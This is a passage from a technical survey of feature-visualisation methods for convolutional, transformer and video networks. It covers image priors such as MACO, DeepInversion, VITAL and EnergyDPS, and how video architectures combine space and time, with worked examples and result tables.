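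Zhu and Cangelosi's 2025 comparison has a milder version of this problem. They use the same procedure for all four networks, optimising the image's frequency components instead of its pixels, but they visualise different units. For the three convolutional networks they visualise channels, and for the transformer they visualise one entry of the residual stream, combined across all tokens. They describe the transformer's images as more dispersed, and attribute this to attention linking distant patches from the start. But a residual-stream entry, unlike a channel, hardly has a privileged axis, so it may mix several features, which could produce much the same look.

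Zhu and Cangelosi's class images are a fairer comparison, because a "ladybug" score means the same thing in all four networks. The transformer's images were again more abstract and diffuse, with less clear boundaries. The choice of unit can't explain this difference. Attention might, but so might the prior or the size of the model. ViT-B/16 has about 86 million parameters, while the largest of the convolutional networks has about 26 million, and Zhu and Cangelosi suggest that larger models give more abstract images. They also judged the differences by eye.

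The choice of units to visualise can also hide differences between networks. Visualising the ladybug class output may give similar images for two networks that use quite different features to recognise ladybugs. Sparse autoencoders can make networks look more alike than they are, because they describe every network's activations as a sum of a few features from a dictionary, even if the network doesn't naturally work that way. *SALVE* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16 and found class-specific features in both, but some of that similarity could come from using the same kind of autoencoder.

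The residual replacement study has stronger evidence of a real similarity between convolutional and transformer networks. It found curve detectors in the second layer of a vision transformer, each tuned to a particular angle and together covering the full range. It traced one of them and found that contrast features fed a line detector, which fed the curve detector, the same sequence earlier researchers had found in InceptionV1. A sparsity penalty alone probably wouldn't reproduce that sequence.

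*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) gives conditions under which single units in two networks must correspond. It considers networks whose activations agree up to a linear map plus a constant shift, both before and after a layer of ReLUs. Each ReLU puts a bend in the network's response where its input crosses zero. A linear map can't remove a bend, so the bends in the two networks must coincide, and every unit that the task uses must match a unit in the other network up to scale. If the task requires at least m such units and the layer has d, then at least a fraction m/d match. For example, if a task requires 1,000 units in a layer of 3,072, about a third are guaranteed to match. However, the theorem assumes that the networks have similar layers and already agree closely, which is uncertain for a convolutional network and a transformer.

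Comparisons between networks also need to match depth. Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, studied how vision transformers represent the orientation of edges, and compared networks at the same relative depth, such as a quarter of the way through. This worked well for most model families, where the curves of orientation representation against relative depth nearly overlapped across model sizes. It worked less well across training methods. In the DINO models, a strong representation of orientation lasted until about 60% of the way through, while in AIMv2, which learns by predicting the next part of its input, it had collapsed by 10%. Units at the same relative depth can therefore be at different stages of processing, even within one architecture. Mohan and colleagues deal with the choice of unit by using residual-stream entries, feed-forward neurons and autoencoder features, along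 with a whole-layer measure that doesn't depend on the layer's axes.

Model inversion reconstructs an image from everything in a layer, so it doesn't require choosing a unit. Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, trained networks to run each stage of a vision model backwards. They compared ViT with DETR, an object detector that puts a transformer on top of a ResNet-50. When they recoloured objects in a photograph, ViT's reconstructions kept the new colours, while DETR's shifted back towards typical ones. Inversion shows what a layer retains about a particular image, but not what any part of the layer responds to. Each network also needs its own inverse, which adds another difference between the networks being compared. For DETR's convolutional part, Rathjens and colleagues needed an inverse with far more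 parameters than the original to get good reconstructions.

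## Constraints that keep the synthesised image readable

Trained inverses and priors both affect the synthesised image. Zhou and colleagues treat any penalty R(x) in the usual objective, a(x) − λR(x), as a hidden assumption that image x has probability proportional to exp(−λR(x)). If natural images follow a different distribution, the result mixes what the unit responds to with what the penalty favours.

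Simonyan and colleagues penalised squared pixel values, which amounts to the unrealistic assumption that images follow a distribution proportional to exp(−λ‖x‖²). This distribution is a separate bell curve for every pixel, so an image drawn at random from it looks like static. The penalty limits how extreme the pixels get, but does nothing to give neighbouring pixels similar values.

### Total variation and jitter

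Total variation penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. It works on any network, but it favours smooth images, and a unit may respond to something that isn't smooth. The absolute differences add up to 3 for an alternating strip of four pixels (0, 1, 0, 1), and to 1 for both a sharp edge (0, 0, 1, 1) and a gradual fade (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1). Some versions square the differences first, which lowers the fade's total to ⅓ and leaves the other two unchanged. The penalty for the edge is then three times the penalty for the fade, so optimisation tends to blur the edge. *Feature Visualization* warns that such penalties suppress real edges along with the noise, and that blurring the image at every step has the same drawback.

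People who use jitter, or small random shifts of the image, assume that the network's real features tolerate such shifts. This assumption is reasonable for a convolutional layer with stride 1, where a shift moves the response to a nearby position and hardly changes the channel's total. It is less safe for a transformer with 16-pixel patches, since a shift of 8 pixels moves half of each patch's content into the next patch. A detector for corners that line up with the patch grid would respond after some shifts but not others, so jitter would weaken the pattern that the detector responds to.

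The best settings can differ even between units in the same layer. Szokalski and Modrzejewski tuned the priors for a diffusion model twice, once for raw channels and once for sparse autoencoder features. The raw channels did best with a mild total variation penalty and some blurring of the gradient. The autoencoder features did best with neither, but needed a penalty that kept the mean and variance of the optimised values close to normal. For one feature, this penalty and stronger random transformations changed the image from a muddy texture to a cable, which matched the real images that activate the feature. With a single setting for both, they might have concluded that one kind of unit was less interpretable when it only needed a different prior.

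### Optimising waves instead of pixels

The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a frequency, a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests fall). In natural images the low-frequency waves are much stronger than the high-frequency ones. *Feature Visualization* therefore optimises the waves instead of the pixels, and scales them so that every frequency starts on an equal footing. Fel and colleagues write this as

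x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z)

where F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, z holds the numbers being optimised, w is a fixed set of weights that are larger for low frequencies, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry.

The weights affect each update twice. The gradient for zₖ is wₖ times the gradient for wave k of the image, and a change in zₖ changes that wave by wₖ times as much. In plain gradient ascent, each wave therefore changes at a rate proportional to wₖ². If wₖ = 1/k and the image gradients are equal, a wave with ten cycles across the image grows 100 times more slowly than a wave with one cycle.

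This method changes the path optimisation takes, but not the maxima it can reach. High frequencies still build up if the gradient keeps increasing them, so the method works only on networks where that doesn't happen.

Vision transformers seem to fail this condition. Fel and colleagues used the Fourier method for the ViT class images mentioned earlier, ten for each ImageNet class, and still got the excess high-frequency energy. They also report, in a single sentence without any spectra, that two older convolutional networks, LeNet and VGG, did not show this excess.

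The evidence doesn't support attributing this to the difference between attention and convolution, because LeNet and VGG also differ from a ViT in depth, age and training. Fel and colleagues suspect depth, and they list ResNet50V2, a convolutional network, alongside ViT among the models on which the older methods fail.

Zhu and Cangelosi still relied on Fourier optimisation in 2025, and it may have contributed to the diffuse look of their ViT images.

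### Fixing the magnitudes: MACO

Fel and colleagues' solution is magnitude constrained optimisation, or MACO. It fixes the magnitude of every wave at its average over natural images and optimises only the phases:

φ* = arg max E_τ[ a(τ(F⁻¹(r e^{iφ}))) ], where r = E_x |F(x)|

Here φ is the set of phases, r is the set of average magnitudes over a collection of photographs such as ImageNet, and τ is a random alteration of the image. E_τ is the average over alterations, and E_x is the average over photographs. The finished image is F⁻¹(r e^{iφ*}).

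The alterations are added noise and a random crop that covers about a quarter of the image on average. The researchers compute r once and reuse it for every network. High-frequency energy can't exceed its natural average, so there is no penalty weight λ to tune. They let the phases vary because experiments on human vision suggest that people recognise objects mainly by phase.

The single linear filter a(x) = w·x, where w now stands for the filter's weights, shows exactly what this costs. Without random alterations, its activation is proportional to

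Σₖ |Wₖ| rₖ cos(φₖ − θₖ)

where |Wₖ| and θₖ are the magnitude and phase of the filter's own wave k. The sum is largest when every φₖ equals θₖ. The resulting picture has the filter's phases but the magnitudes of an average photograph. Blurring the filter with a bell curve changes its magnitudes and leaves its phases alone, so MACO would produce the same picture for a sharp filter and a blurred copy of it. Plain activation maximisation, which returns a picture of the filter itself, would show the difference.

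The same limit applies to deeper units, although they have no such formula. A unit that responds to stripes of one exact width would be most active on an image with nearly all its energy at one frequency, and MACO doesn't allow such an image. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative picture may need to depart from the natural spectrum.

MACO's images also showed a trade-off between activation and naturalness on FlexiViT, a vision transformer that can work with several patch sizes. With random cropping and noise, the images reached an average class score of about 5. Without the crop they reached 8.2, and without the crop or the noise 11.7. At each step the images also moved further from real photographs of the class, as measured inside the network.

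In December 2025, *Back to the Baseline* still described MACO as probably the latest method for making these images look more natural.

### Batch-normalisation statistics

A natural spectrum doesn't guarantee natural content, since shuffling a photograph's phases leaves its magnitudes intact and destroys the scene. Another approach is to constrain the activations inside the network. Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, did this with DeepInversion, the method that relies on stored batch-normalisation averages. It adds this penalty to total variation and the squared-pixel penalty:

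R(x) = Σₗ ‖μₗ(x) − μ̂ₗ‖ + Σₗ ‖σₗ²(x) − σ̂ₗ²‖

μₗ(x) and σₗ²(x) are the mean and variance of each channel in layer l over a batch of synthesised images, and μ̂ₗ and σ̂ₗ² are the stored values.

One of their experiments shows how much the stored statistics contribute. The researchers synthesised images from a ResNet-34 trained to sort small photographs into ten categories, then trained a new ResNet-18 to imitate it using only those images. When the images were synthesised with no prior, the new network reached 13.6% accuracy. Adding total variation and the squared-pixel penalty raised this to 30.0%, and adding the stored statistics raised it to 91.4%, close to the original network's 95.4%.

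The statistics describe a whole dataset, so the method works best on large batches. Görgün and colleagues applied it to ResNet50 and used CLIP to classify the synthesised images. CLIP classified 29.9% of the images correctly when they were synthesised in batches of 64, but only 4.7% when they were synthesised one at a time. This is probably because a single picture of a candle has to match averages taken over all 1,000 categories, so it picks up features of other things.

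Yin and colleagues assume that activations follow a bell curve, which a mean and a variance describe completely, but real activations often have a different shape. In a channel with four positions, the values (1, 1, 1, 5) have mean 2 and variance 3, and the values (0.27, 0.27, 3.73, 3.73) have almost the same mean and variance. DeepInversion's penalty therefore treats the two sets as the same, even though the first could be one clear detection and the second a pattern repeated over half the image.

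Transformers normally lack these stored values, and researchers have worked around this in several ways:

- *InvCoSS* (2025), a method for medical images, runs the trained transformer over its training data once and records the means and variances of its blocks. This works only for someone who has the training data.
- *Patch Rebirth* (2025) borrows batch normalisation from convolutional networks to get clearer pictures from a CLIP transformer, much as Stergiou and Deligiannis do with their verifier network for video.
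- *Plug-In Inversion* (2022) drops the statistics and relies on random alterations of the image.

Requiring a transformer's synthesised image to match a convolutional network's statistics makes the two architectures harder to compare. The image may look convolutional solely because of that constraint.

### Matching whole distributions: VITAL

Görgün and colleagues designed VITAL to avoid both the stored statistics and the bell curve. It takes real reference images, records how strongly each channel responds across each image, and optimises a new image until it produces the same distribution of responses in each channel. For a class output, the references are 50 random photographs of the class. For an internal unit, they are the image patches that activate it most. VITAL doesn't maximise the unit's activation, so it is closer to model inversion than to activation maximisation, although Görgün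 and colleagues call it feature visualisation.

The matching works by sorting. Suppose one channel has four positions and responds to the synthesised image with z = (4, 1, 3, 0). It responds to two reference photographs with (0, 6, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0, 4).

1. Sort each reference: (0, 1, 1, 6) and (0, 0, 2, 4).
2. Average them rank by rank: (0, 0.5, 1.5, 5).
3. Give these values to the positions of z in order of rank. The largest entry of z is in the first position, so that position gets 5. The next largest is in the third, which gets 1.5. The target is therefore (5, 0.5, 1.5, 0).
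4. Compute the mean squared difference between z and the target: (1 + 0.25 + 2.25 + 0)/4 = 0.875.
5. Change the image to reduce this number. Here that means raising the first response and lowering the second and third.

In this example the synthesised image had two strong responses, 4 and 3, while each photograph had only one that stood out. Matching strengthens one of the synthesised image's responses and weakens the other, which is how VITAL discourages the repeated patterns that other methods produce. Matching would also distinguish the two channels that DeepInversion treats as the same.

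Sorting discards the position of each response. The strongest response was in the second position in one photograph and the fourth in the other, but VITAL leaves it in the first. The method therefore controls how much of each feature appears but not how the features fit together, which may be why it has trouble with complicated objects. Görgün and colleagues mention failures on ambulances and vacuum cleaners, and say that losing local detail gave a Persian cat an unrealistic structure.

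Matching every channel also brings in things the unit ignores. A unit that detects animal faces may fire mostly on photographs with grass, and plain matching would then add grass to the image. To prevent this, VITAL multiplies each activation by a relevance score before matching. The score comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that passes a unit's output backwards through the network and divides it among the earlier activations that contributed to it. In one ResNet50 example, a unit detects ears, and two channels in an earlier block respond strongly to the same photograph, one to the ears and the other to the background. Only the ear channel gets a high relevance score.

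### VITAL's comparison on five networks

Görgün and colleagues synthesised three images for every ImageNet category on three convolutional networks and two transformers. They measured how often the network that produced an image assigned it to the intended category. They also gave the images to CLIP, which had to pick the right category out of 1,000 using text descriptions. The last column of the table shows how often CLIP was right about real photographs that the network had classified correctly.

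| Network | Type | MACO: own network | VITAL: own network | MACO: CLIP | VITAL: CLIP | Photographs: CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Convolutional | 29.43% | 99.90% | 12.87% | 66.62% | 69.11% |
| ConvNeXt-base | Convolutional | 66.07% | 99.97% | 7.20% | 63.53% | 65.66% |
| DenseNet121 | Convolutional | 9.20% | 99.93% | 9.33% | 58.70% | 70.64% |
| ViT-L-16 | Transformer | 44.33% | 99.80% | 3.93% | 68.17% | 64.78% |
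| ViT-L-32 | Transformer | 24.87% | 89.60% | 17.53% | 55.97% | 65.83% |

MACO does not consistently work better on either convolutional networks or transformers. Measured by the networks' own accuracy, its best and worst results both come from convolutional networks (ConvNeXt-base and DenseNet121), with the transformers in between. On the CLIP test, the best and worst results both come from transformers. Testing only DenseNet121 and ViT-L-16 would have suggested that MACO suits transformers better by accuracy, but convolutional networks better by CLIP score. The older Fourier method did worse than MACO on every network by CLIP score, and on all but DenseNet121 by accuracy.

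A network can misclassify an image made to maximise one of its own class scores, because raising one score doesn't stop others from rising. For example, ResNet50 gave MACO's "Maltese dog" image a 41% probability of being a silky terrier and 20% of being a coral reef.

High accuracy doesn't prove much either. Plug-In Inversion scored 100% on all five networks, but CLIP recognised at best 38% of its images, for ViT-L-32, and only 2% for ConvNeXt. VITAL's accuracy on ResNet50 follows almost automatically from its method. ResNet50's classifier averages each channel of the last block and takes a weighted sum of those averages. If the sorted activations match those of the reference photographs, the averages match too, and the class score equals the photographs' average score.

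The CLIP results are more informative because the synthesis did not use CLIP. VITAL's results are close to those for real photographs on most of the networks, and slightly better on ViT-L-16.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The figures for MACO and the Fourier method were measured on images of 224 × 224 pixels, while Fel and colleagues scored images of 512 × 512. The smaller size probably didn't cause the poor results, since MACO's accuracy on ResNet50 fell to 2.1% when Görgün and colleagues tried 1,024 pixels. Still, Fel and colleagues reported that six other classifiers recognised between 82% and 97% of MACO's images from ResNet50V2. The two papers used different ResNet versions, image sizes and optimisers, any of which might explain the gap.

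Görgün and colleagues also set VITAL's layer weights separately for some networks. The last block counts 100 times as much as the others in DenseNet121, and a tenth as much in ViT-L-32. Apart from image size, they describe only one set of MACO settings. The comparison may therefore overstate VITAL's advantage over MACO, though it does show that VITAL can give recognisable class images on all five networks.

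The paper's transformer results cover only class outputs. Its pictures of internal units come from ResNet50, and it leaves to future work a relevance method designed for transformers.

### What the reference images contribute

MACO uses photographs only for their average spectrum, but VITAL uses the activations of photographs that show the class. Some of what appears in a VITAL picture may therefore come from those photographs rather than from what the unit encodes.

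One of Görgün and colleagues' own tests suggests this happens. They added images from outside the class to the references for ResNet50 class outputs. With 5, 10 and 20 such images, ResNet50 still classified at least 99.8% of the results correctly, but CLIP's accuracy fell from 66.6% to 61.0%, 56.2% and 47.3%. Only the references changed. If bad references can make a picture less recognisable with little effect on the network's own accuracy, good references can presumably make it more recognisable in the same way.

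Relevance scores reduce the problem but make the image harder to read. For the class "agaric", a type of mushroom, the image made without them looks more like a whole mushroom. With them, only the cap and the colour of its spore print remain, which suggests that ResNet50 hardly uses the stem. Görgün and colleagues call this a trade-off between an image people can understand and one that is faithful to the network's reasoning. Their main class results don't use relevance scores, so the high CLIP figures are for the more readable images.

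Activation maximisation doesn't necessarily produce more faithful images. A test on 90 internal ResNet50 units compared each unit's activation on synthesised images with its activation on the 50 photographs that activated it most. MACO and Fourier images activated the units less than the photographs did, and VITAL images slightly more. The top photographs are a demanding standard, but an image meant to maximise a unit's activation should exceed it.

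### Learned generators

A learned generator is a still stronger prior. Researchers train a network G to turn a short list of numbers v into a realistic image, and then optimise v instead of the pixels:

v* = arg max a(G(v)), x* = G(v*)

This works with any architecture that provides gradients, but the generator must be able to produce whatever excites the unit. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026), a paper on reconstructing private training data, points out that a generator needs training data close to the target's distribution. A generator trained on everyday photographs would be a poor choice for a network trained on X-rays.

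Generators give the most realistic pictures, but nobody can cleanly separate the generator's contribution from the network's. Suppose a unit responds only to dogs' ears. The generator's training photographs nearly always showed those ears with the rest of the dog, so the generator will probably draw a whole dog, and a viewer will conclude that the unit detects dogs. Fel and colleagues and Görgün and colleagues both avoided generators for this reason.

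### The trade-off as a formula: EnergyDPS

Zhou and colleagues' ideal distribution, proportional to p(x)·exp(βa(x)), also shows how much readability is lost with each gain in faithfulness. Faithfulness here is the average activation m of a set of images, and readability is how close the set stays to p, the distribution of natural images.

Let Z(β) be the average of exp(βa(x)) over natural images. The smallest possible departure, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

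D = βm − log Z(β)

The derivative of log Z(β) with respect to β is m, so when m rises, the terms that come from the change in β cancel, leaving dD/dm = β. D therefore grows at a rate of β per unit of activation, and β also rises with m.

For example, suppose 90% of natural images give a unit an activation of 0, 9% give 1, and 1% give 2. The table shows what happens as β increases.

| Setting | Share at 0 | Share at 1 | Share at 2 | Average activation | Departure D |
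|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.11 | 0 |
| exp(β) = 10 | 32% | 32% | 36% | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| exp(β) = 100 | 1% | 8% | 91% | 1.90 | 4.06 |
| Only the strongest | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.00 | 4.61 |

Raising the average from 1.04 to 1.90 triples the departure. Activation maximisation goes further than the last row because it returns a single image instead of a varied set.

A single best image can be misleading even with a perfect prior. In the bell-curve distribution behind the squared-pixel penalty, the most probable image is one flat colour, although practically every image drawn from it is static. Zhou and colleagues therefore propose drawing samples instead of searching for a peak. Their method, EnergyDPS, uses a diffusion model as its stand-in for p:

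1. Start from pure noise.
2. Use the diffusion model to predict the clean image x̂₀ hidden in the current noisy one.
3. Take the model's normal denoising step.
4. Add a small step in the direction that raises a(x̂₀), scaled by β.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no noise is left.

The researchers prove that a suitable correction at each step would give exactly the distribution they want. Nobody knows how to compute that correction for a real diffusion model, so step 4 is an approximation.

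Sampling images at several activation strengths can show more about a feature than looking only at its peak. For one feature, images with low activations showed green, court-like surfaces with line markings, while those with high activations showed a tennis ball, which is probably all that activation maximisation would have shown.

Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on 100 random features learned from DINOv3 with a variant of the sparse autoencoder. The DINOv3 family includes transformers and convolutional networks, but they used a convolutional one, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works on a transformer. They tuned each method to reach similar activations. EnergyDPS scored 0.58 on QualiCLIP, an automatic measure of image quality, against 0.42 for MACO, and raters also found its images easier to interpret. In a later layer, however, the two methods had nearly the same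 QualiCLIP score.

The MACO result needs some caution because the baseline may have been weaker than the method Fel and colleagues proposed. The paper's appendix expands the name as "Masked Augmentation-Consistency Optimization" and describes a method that optimises pixels directly, which isn't what they proposed.

EnergyDPS also brings back the problem with learned generators, since it uses a diffusion model. When Zhou and colleagues replaced their diffusion model with one trained only on faces, QualiCLIP fell to 0.48, still above MACO's score. NRQM, a second quality measure, barely changed, from 6.78 to 6.74. A model trained only on faces can't be a good prior for 100 random features, so these measures evidently reflect how polished an image looks more than whether it explains the feature.

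Checking the activation isn't enough either. In another experiment, the researchers guided the sampling towards both a feature and a text description of a great white shark. The feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7 while the match with the text rose from 4 to 41, and the content of the images changed completely. Very different images can activate the same feature to a similar degree, and whatever else guides the synthesis determines which of them appears.

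Zhou and colleagues accept that a natural-image prior can hide evidence the model uses. For example, CaffeNet classified coloured static as a bell pepper, but a good diffusion prior would almost never produce that static.

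## How video networks combine space and time, and the first visualisations of them

The priors described so far apply to still images. A synthesised video also needs a constraint on how each frame changes into the next, and the right one depends partly on how the network processes time. Most of the networks below learned action recognition, which means identifying the action in a short clip, such as archery or playing the cello, from a fixed list.

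### Separate streams for appearance and motion

Two-stream networks, which Simonyan and Zisserman introduced in 2014, combine two convolutional networks. One receives ordinary colour frames. The other receives optical flow, which records how far each pixel has moved horizontally and vertically between consecutive frames, so it doesn't have to learn motion from pixels. Because flow contains no colours or textures, this second network can learn that something round is rolling to the left without learning what a billiard ball looks like.

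The simplest version combines the two networks' class scores at the end. Later versions fuse the streams at an intermediate layer, so units after it can respond to a particular object moving in a particular way.

### Convolution over space and time

A 3D convolution slides a filter across height, width and time together. A typical filter covers 3 × 3 positions in 3 consecutive frames. With filters of this size, a layer with 64 input and 64 output channels has 3 × 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 = 110,592 weights.

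Tran, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Spatiotemporal Convolutions for Action Recognition*, split each such layer into two steps, a design they call (2+1)D. Spatial filters first process each frame separately and produce M intermediate channels. After a ReLU, temporal filters combine three frames at each position. To keep the number of weights the same, they set

M = t d² N₁N₂ / (d² N₁ + t N₂), rounded down

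where d is the filter's width, t is the number of frames it covers, and N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of channels going in and out. In the example, M = 110,592 / 768 = 144. The spatial step has 9 × 64 × 144 = 82,944 weights and the temporal step has 3 × 144 × 64 = 27,648, which add up to 110,592 again. The match isn't always exact. Going from 64 to 128 channels, the formula gives 230.4, and rounding down leaves the pair of steps 384 weights short of 221,184.

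The factorised layer has the same number of weights as a single 3D layer but an extra ReLU, so it can compute some functions that the 3D layer can't. It also seems easier to train. In Tran and colleagues' experiments, it had a lower error than full 3D convolution even on the training videos, and the gap was larger with 34 layers than with 18.

Factorising also limits the movements a layer can represent. For example, in one spatial dimension, a filter that detects a dot moving one position to the right per frame has weights (1, 0, 0) for the first frame, (0, 1, 0) for the second and (0, 0, 1) for the third. A single spatial filter followed by a single temporal filter applies the same spatial pattern to every frame and can only change its strength. It can detect a dot that brightens or fades, but detecting the moving dot takes three spatial filters. Each of the 64 filters in the full 3D layer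 has one spatial pattern per frame, which makes 64 × 3 = 192 patterns, and the factorised layer has only 144 spatial filters to build them from. It therefore can't represent some combinations of movements that the full 3D layer can.

The split also creates 144 intermediate channels that have no counterpart in a full 3D layer, so a researcher comparing the two designs should probably visualise the channels after the temporal step.

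Tran and colleagues also tried using 3D convolution only in the early layers, because they expected motion to matter mostly there. These mixed networks were 3–4% more accurate on single clips than purely spatial networks of similar capacity, and matched the accuracy of 3D networks that had three times as many weights.

Channel-separated convolution gives each channel its own 3 × 3 × 3 filter and uses a separate 1 × 1 × 1 convolution to mix the channels at each position. With 64 channels, this takes 27 × 64 + 64 × 64 = 5,824 weights, about a nineteenth of the number in the full layer.

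### Attention over space and time

A video transformer can cut every frame into patches and treat each patch as a token. With 196 patches per frame, a clip of 8 frames gives 1,568 tokens. In joint attention, each token attends to all 1,568.

Bertasius, Wang and Torresani (2021), in *Is Space-Time Attention All You Need for Video Understanding?*, proposed divided attention, which needs less computation than joint attention. Each patch first attends to the 8 patches at its own position across the frames, then to the 196 patches in its own frame, for a total of 204 comparisons. With 32 frames, joint attention needs 6,272 comparisons per patch and divided attention needs 228. Joint attention ran out of GPU memory at that length. These counts leave out the class token, which adds one comparison to joint attention and two to divided attention.

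Within one block, divided attention still connects every pair of patches. Suppose a ball is at position A in frame 1 and position B in frame 2. The temporal step passes information from A in frame 1 to A in frame 2, and the spatial step can then pass it to B in frame 2. But the block never compares B in frame 2 directly with the ball's patch in frame 1, only with a token that already combines information from several frames.

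Video versions of the Swin transformer use windowed attention, which restricts each patch to a box of neighbours and shifts the boxes between layers so that information can spread. Bertasius and colleagues tested a related scheme without shifted windows, in which a patch attends first to a neighbourhood half the frame's height and width, then to every second patch in each direction across the whole clip. They also tested axial attention, which attends along time, width and height in turn.

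Every version started from the same pretrained image transformer and was tested on two datasets. Kinetics-400 covers 400 human actions. Something-Something V2 has classes that apply to any object, such as "moving something from left to right".

| Attention | Comparisons per patch | Parameters | Kinetics-400 | Something-Something V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within each frame only | 196 | 85.9M | 76.9% | 36.6% |
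| Joint | 1,568 | 85.9M | 77.4% | 58.5% |
| Divided | 204 | 121.4M | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Local, then sparse | 588 | 121.4M | 75.9% | 56.3% |
| Axial | 36 | 156.8M | 73.5% | 56.2% |

Divided attention did best on both datasets. Bertasius and colleagues say the likely reason is that it has 41% more parameters than joint attention. The first row matters more for visualisation, because a network that never relates one frame to another came within 1.1 points of the best result on Kinetics. If a Kinetics network's synthesised videos show little motion, the network may have learned little about motion. Researchers can test this by changing the motion in its input.

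### What each design should make easy or hard

The table below lists expectations based on how each design connects space and time. They are not findings, and a network with enough layers and training data may overcome any of these difficulties.

| Design | Should be easy to represent | Should be harder to represent |
|---|---|---|
| Two streams | Motion, whatever is moving | The link between a motion and an object, before the streams meet |
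| Full 3D convolution | Short movements of a specific pattern | Long sequences, in early layers |
| (2+1)D convolution | Patterns that appear or fade in place | Many different movements in one layer |
| Channel-separated convolution | One movement for each feature | Several movements of the same feature |
| Joint attention | Links between any two moments and places | Local motion, when training data are scarce |
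| Divided attention | Changes at a fixed position | Direct matches between a fast object's old and new positions |
| Windowed attention | Local motion | Events that link distant parts of the frame |

The entry on long sequences follows from the receptive field formula. With filters that span three frames and move one frame at a time, n layers cover 1 + 2n frames, so a 16-frame clip takes eight layers. By then the network has usually shrunk the image. *Learning from Videos with Deep Convolutional LSTM Networks* (2019) uses this point to argue for the convolutional LSTM, which reads the frames in order and updates a stored grid of values after each one. Even its first layer can therefore use information from much earlier frames.

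Mänttäri, Broomé and colleagues (2020) compared the two designs directly in *Interpreting video features*. They trained a 3D convolutional network, I3D, and a convolutional LSTM on Something-Something V2, then used attribution rather than synthesis to look for the frames each network relied on. For each real clip, they used gradient descent to learn a mask that chose which of the 16 frames to "freeze", replacing each chosen frame with a copy of the one before. The mask was optimised to lower the class score as much as possible, with a penalty to keep it short.

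The masks averaged 6.2 frames for I3D and 9.9 for the LSTM, which fits the expectation that 3D convolution favours short events. I3D also focused on fewer regions of each frame, an average of 1.6 compared with 3.6 for the LSTM. Reversing the masked frames lowered both networks' scores less than freezing them did. The gap was 0.20 for I3D and 0.08 for the LSTM, so I3D apparently depended more on whether something moved than on the order of the frames.

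Besides handling time differently, the two networks differ in size and accuracy. I3D had 12.5 million parameters and the LSTM 1.3 million, and their F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) were 0.43 and 0.23. Mänttäri and colleagues compared them on eleven classes where their scores were closer, which reduced the difference in accuracy but not in size. They also tried larger LSTMs, which would have been a closer match, but these were no more accurate.

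### The first synthesised images

Early visualisations of 3D networks started from real clips. *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks* (2014) used deconvolution, which projects a channel's activation on a clip back to the pixels. One channel responded both to movements on a balance beam and to hammering, which has a similar motion. Later methods, such as those in *Saliency Tubes* (2019) and *Class Feature Pyramids for Video Explanation* (Stergiou, Kapidis and colleagues), also explain how a 3D network responds to a given video.

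Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2017), in *Temporal Segment Networks for Action Recognition in Videos*, synthesised class images from noise for both streams of a two-stream network to see the effect of a new training method. Such a network normally learns from one short snippet at a time. Their method divides each video into segments, takes a random snippet from each, and trains the network on the combined prediction.

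With ordinary training, the colour stream's image for "diving" mainly showed water and diving platforms, and the flow stream's image seemed to show the motion of waves. With the new training, the images focused on people, and the colour image contained several poses from different stages of a dive. The colour stream takes one frame at a time, so its image can show these stages but not their order.

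Wang and colleagues picked five classes at random from each of two datasets, but judged the images by eye. Both versions used the same convolutional design, so the difference came from the training. The images from a 3D network and a video transformer could differ just as much because the two were trained on different data or in different ways, rather than because of their architectures.

### Appearance and motion in the same unit

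The most detailed early study is by Feichtenhofer, Pinz and colleagues (2018), *What have we learned from deep representations for action recognition?* They worked mainly with a two-stream network that fuses its streams at the last convolutional layer and was trained on the 101 actions in the UCF101 dataset. Starting from noise, they optimised a colour image and a sequence of flow maps together to excite one channel.

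Their smoothness penalty extends total variation to video by treating space and time separately:

R(x) = Σ [ κ((∇ₕx)² + (∇ᵥx)²) + χ(∇ₜx)² ]

Here ∇ₕx and ∇ᵥx are the differences between horizontal and vertical neighbours, and ∇ₜx is the difference between one frame and the next. The weight κ controls smoothness in space, and χ controls smoothness in time. A second penalty limits the size of the values. The researchers applied the penalties to each stream separately and varied χ only for the flow stream.

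One channel in the fusion layer seemed to respond to billiards. Its colour image contained blobs of several colours, and under a strong temporal penalty its flow showed round objects moving in straight lines. Without that penalty (χ = 0), the flow showed an explosion in all directions, which Feichtenhofer and colleagues compare to the moment when the white ball hits the others. The colour image also changed, even though its own penalty stayed the same. They take this as evidence that the channel responds to combinations of appearance and motion. In 2020 they extended the study by recording how units respond to test videos, and found that the billiards channel also responded to other ball sports.

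Another channel seemed to respond to playing the tabla, a pair of hand drums. With strong smoothing in space and time, the images highlighted a skin-coloured patch moving horizontally, perhaps the drummer's head. With no temporal penalty, they showed the drum with hand-like shapes above it and rapid vibration where the hands would strike. Someone who saw only one version might have called the channel a head detector or a drumming detector, depending on which they saw.

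In earlier layers, changing χ altered the speed of the motion but not its direction. One channel always showed blobs moving upwards, slowly under a strong penalty and faster without one. Feichtenhofer and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to recognise a direction of motion at various speeds, which would help it recognise running at any speed.

The class images also revealed a quirk of the dataset. The network distinguished applying lipstick from applying eye make-up more than 90% of the time, although the two look much alike. The flow image for lipstick included moving eyes, whereas people keep their eyes still while applying eye make-up. The network had apparently learned to use this difference.

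### How a temporal penalty sets the speed

The tabla and billiards examples show how much the temporal penalty matters. For a network that takes ordinary frames, a simple pattern shows why. Let x(s, t) = sin(k(s − vt)) be a set of stripes, where s is position, t is time in frames, v is the speed in pixels per frame, and k is larger for finer stripes. If changes between neighbouring pixels and frames are small enough to treat as derivatives, the average penalty is

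R = (k²/2)(κ + χv²)

The temporal part grows with the square of the speed and with k², so at the same speed it is larger for fine detail than for coarse detail.

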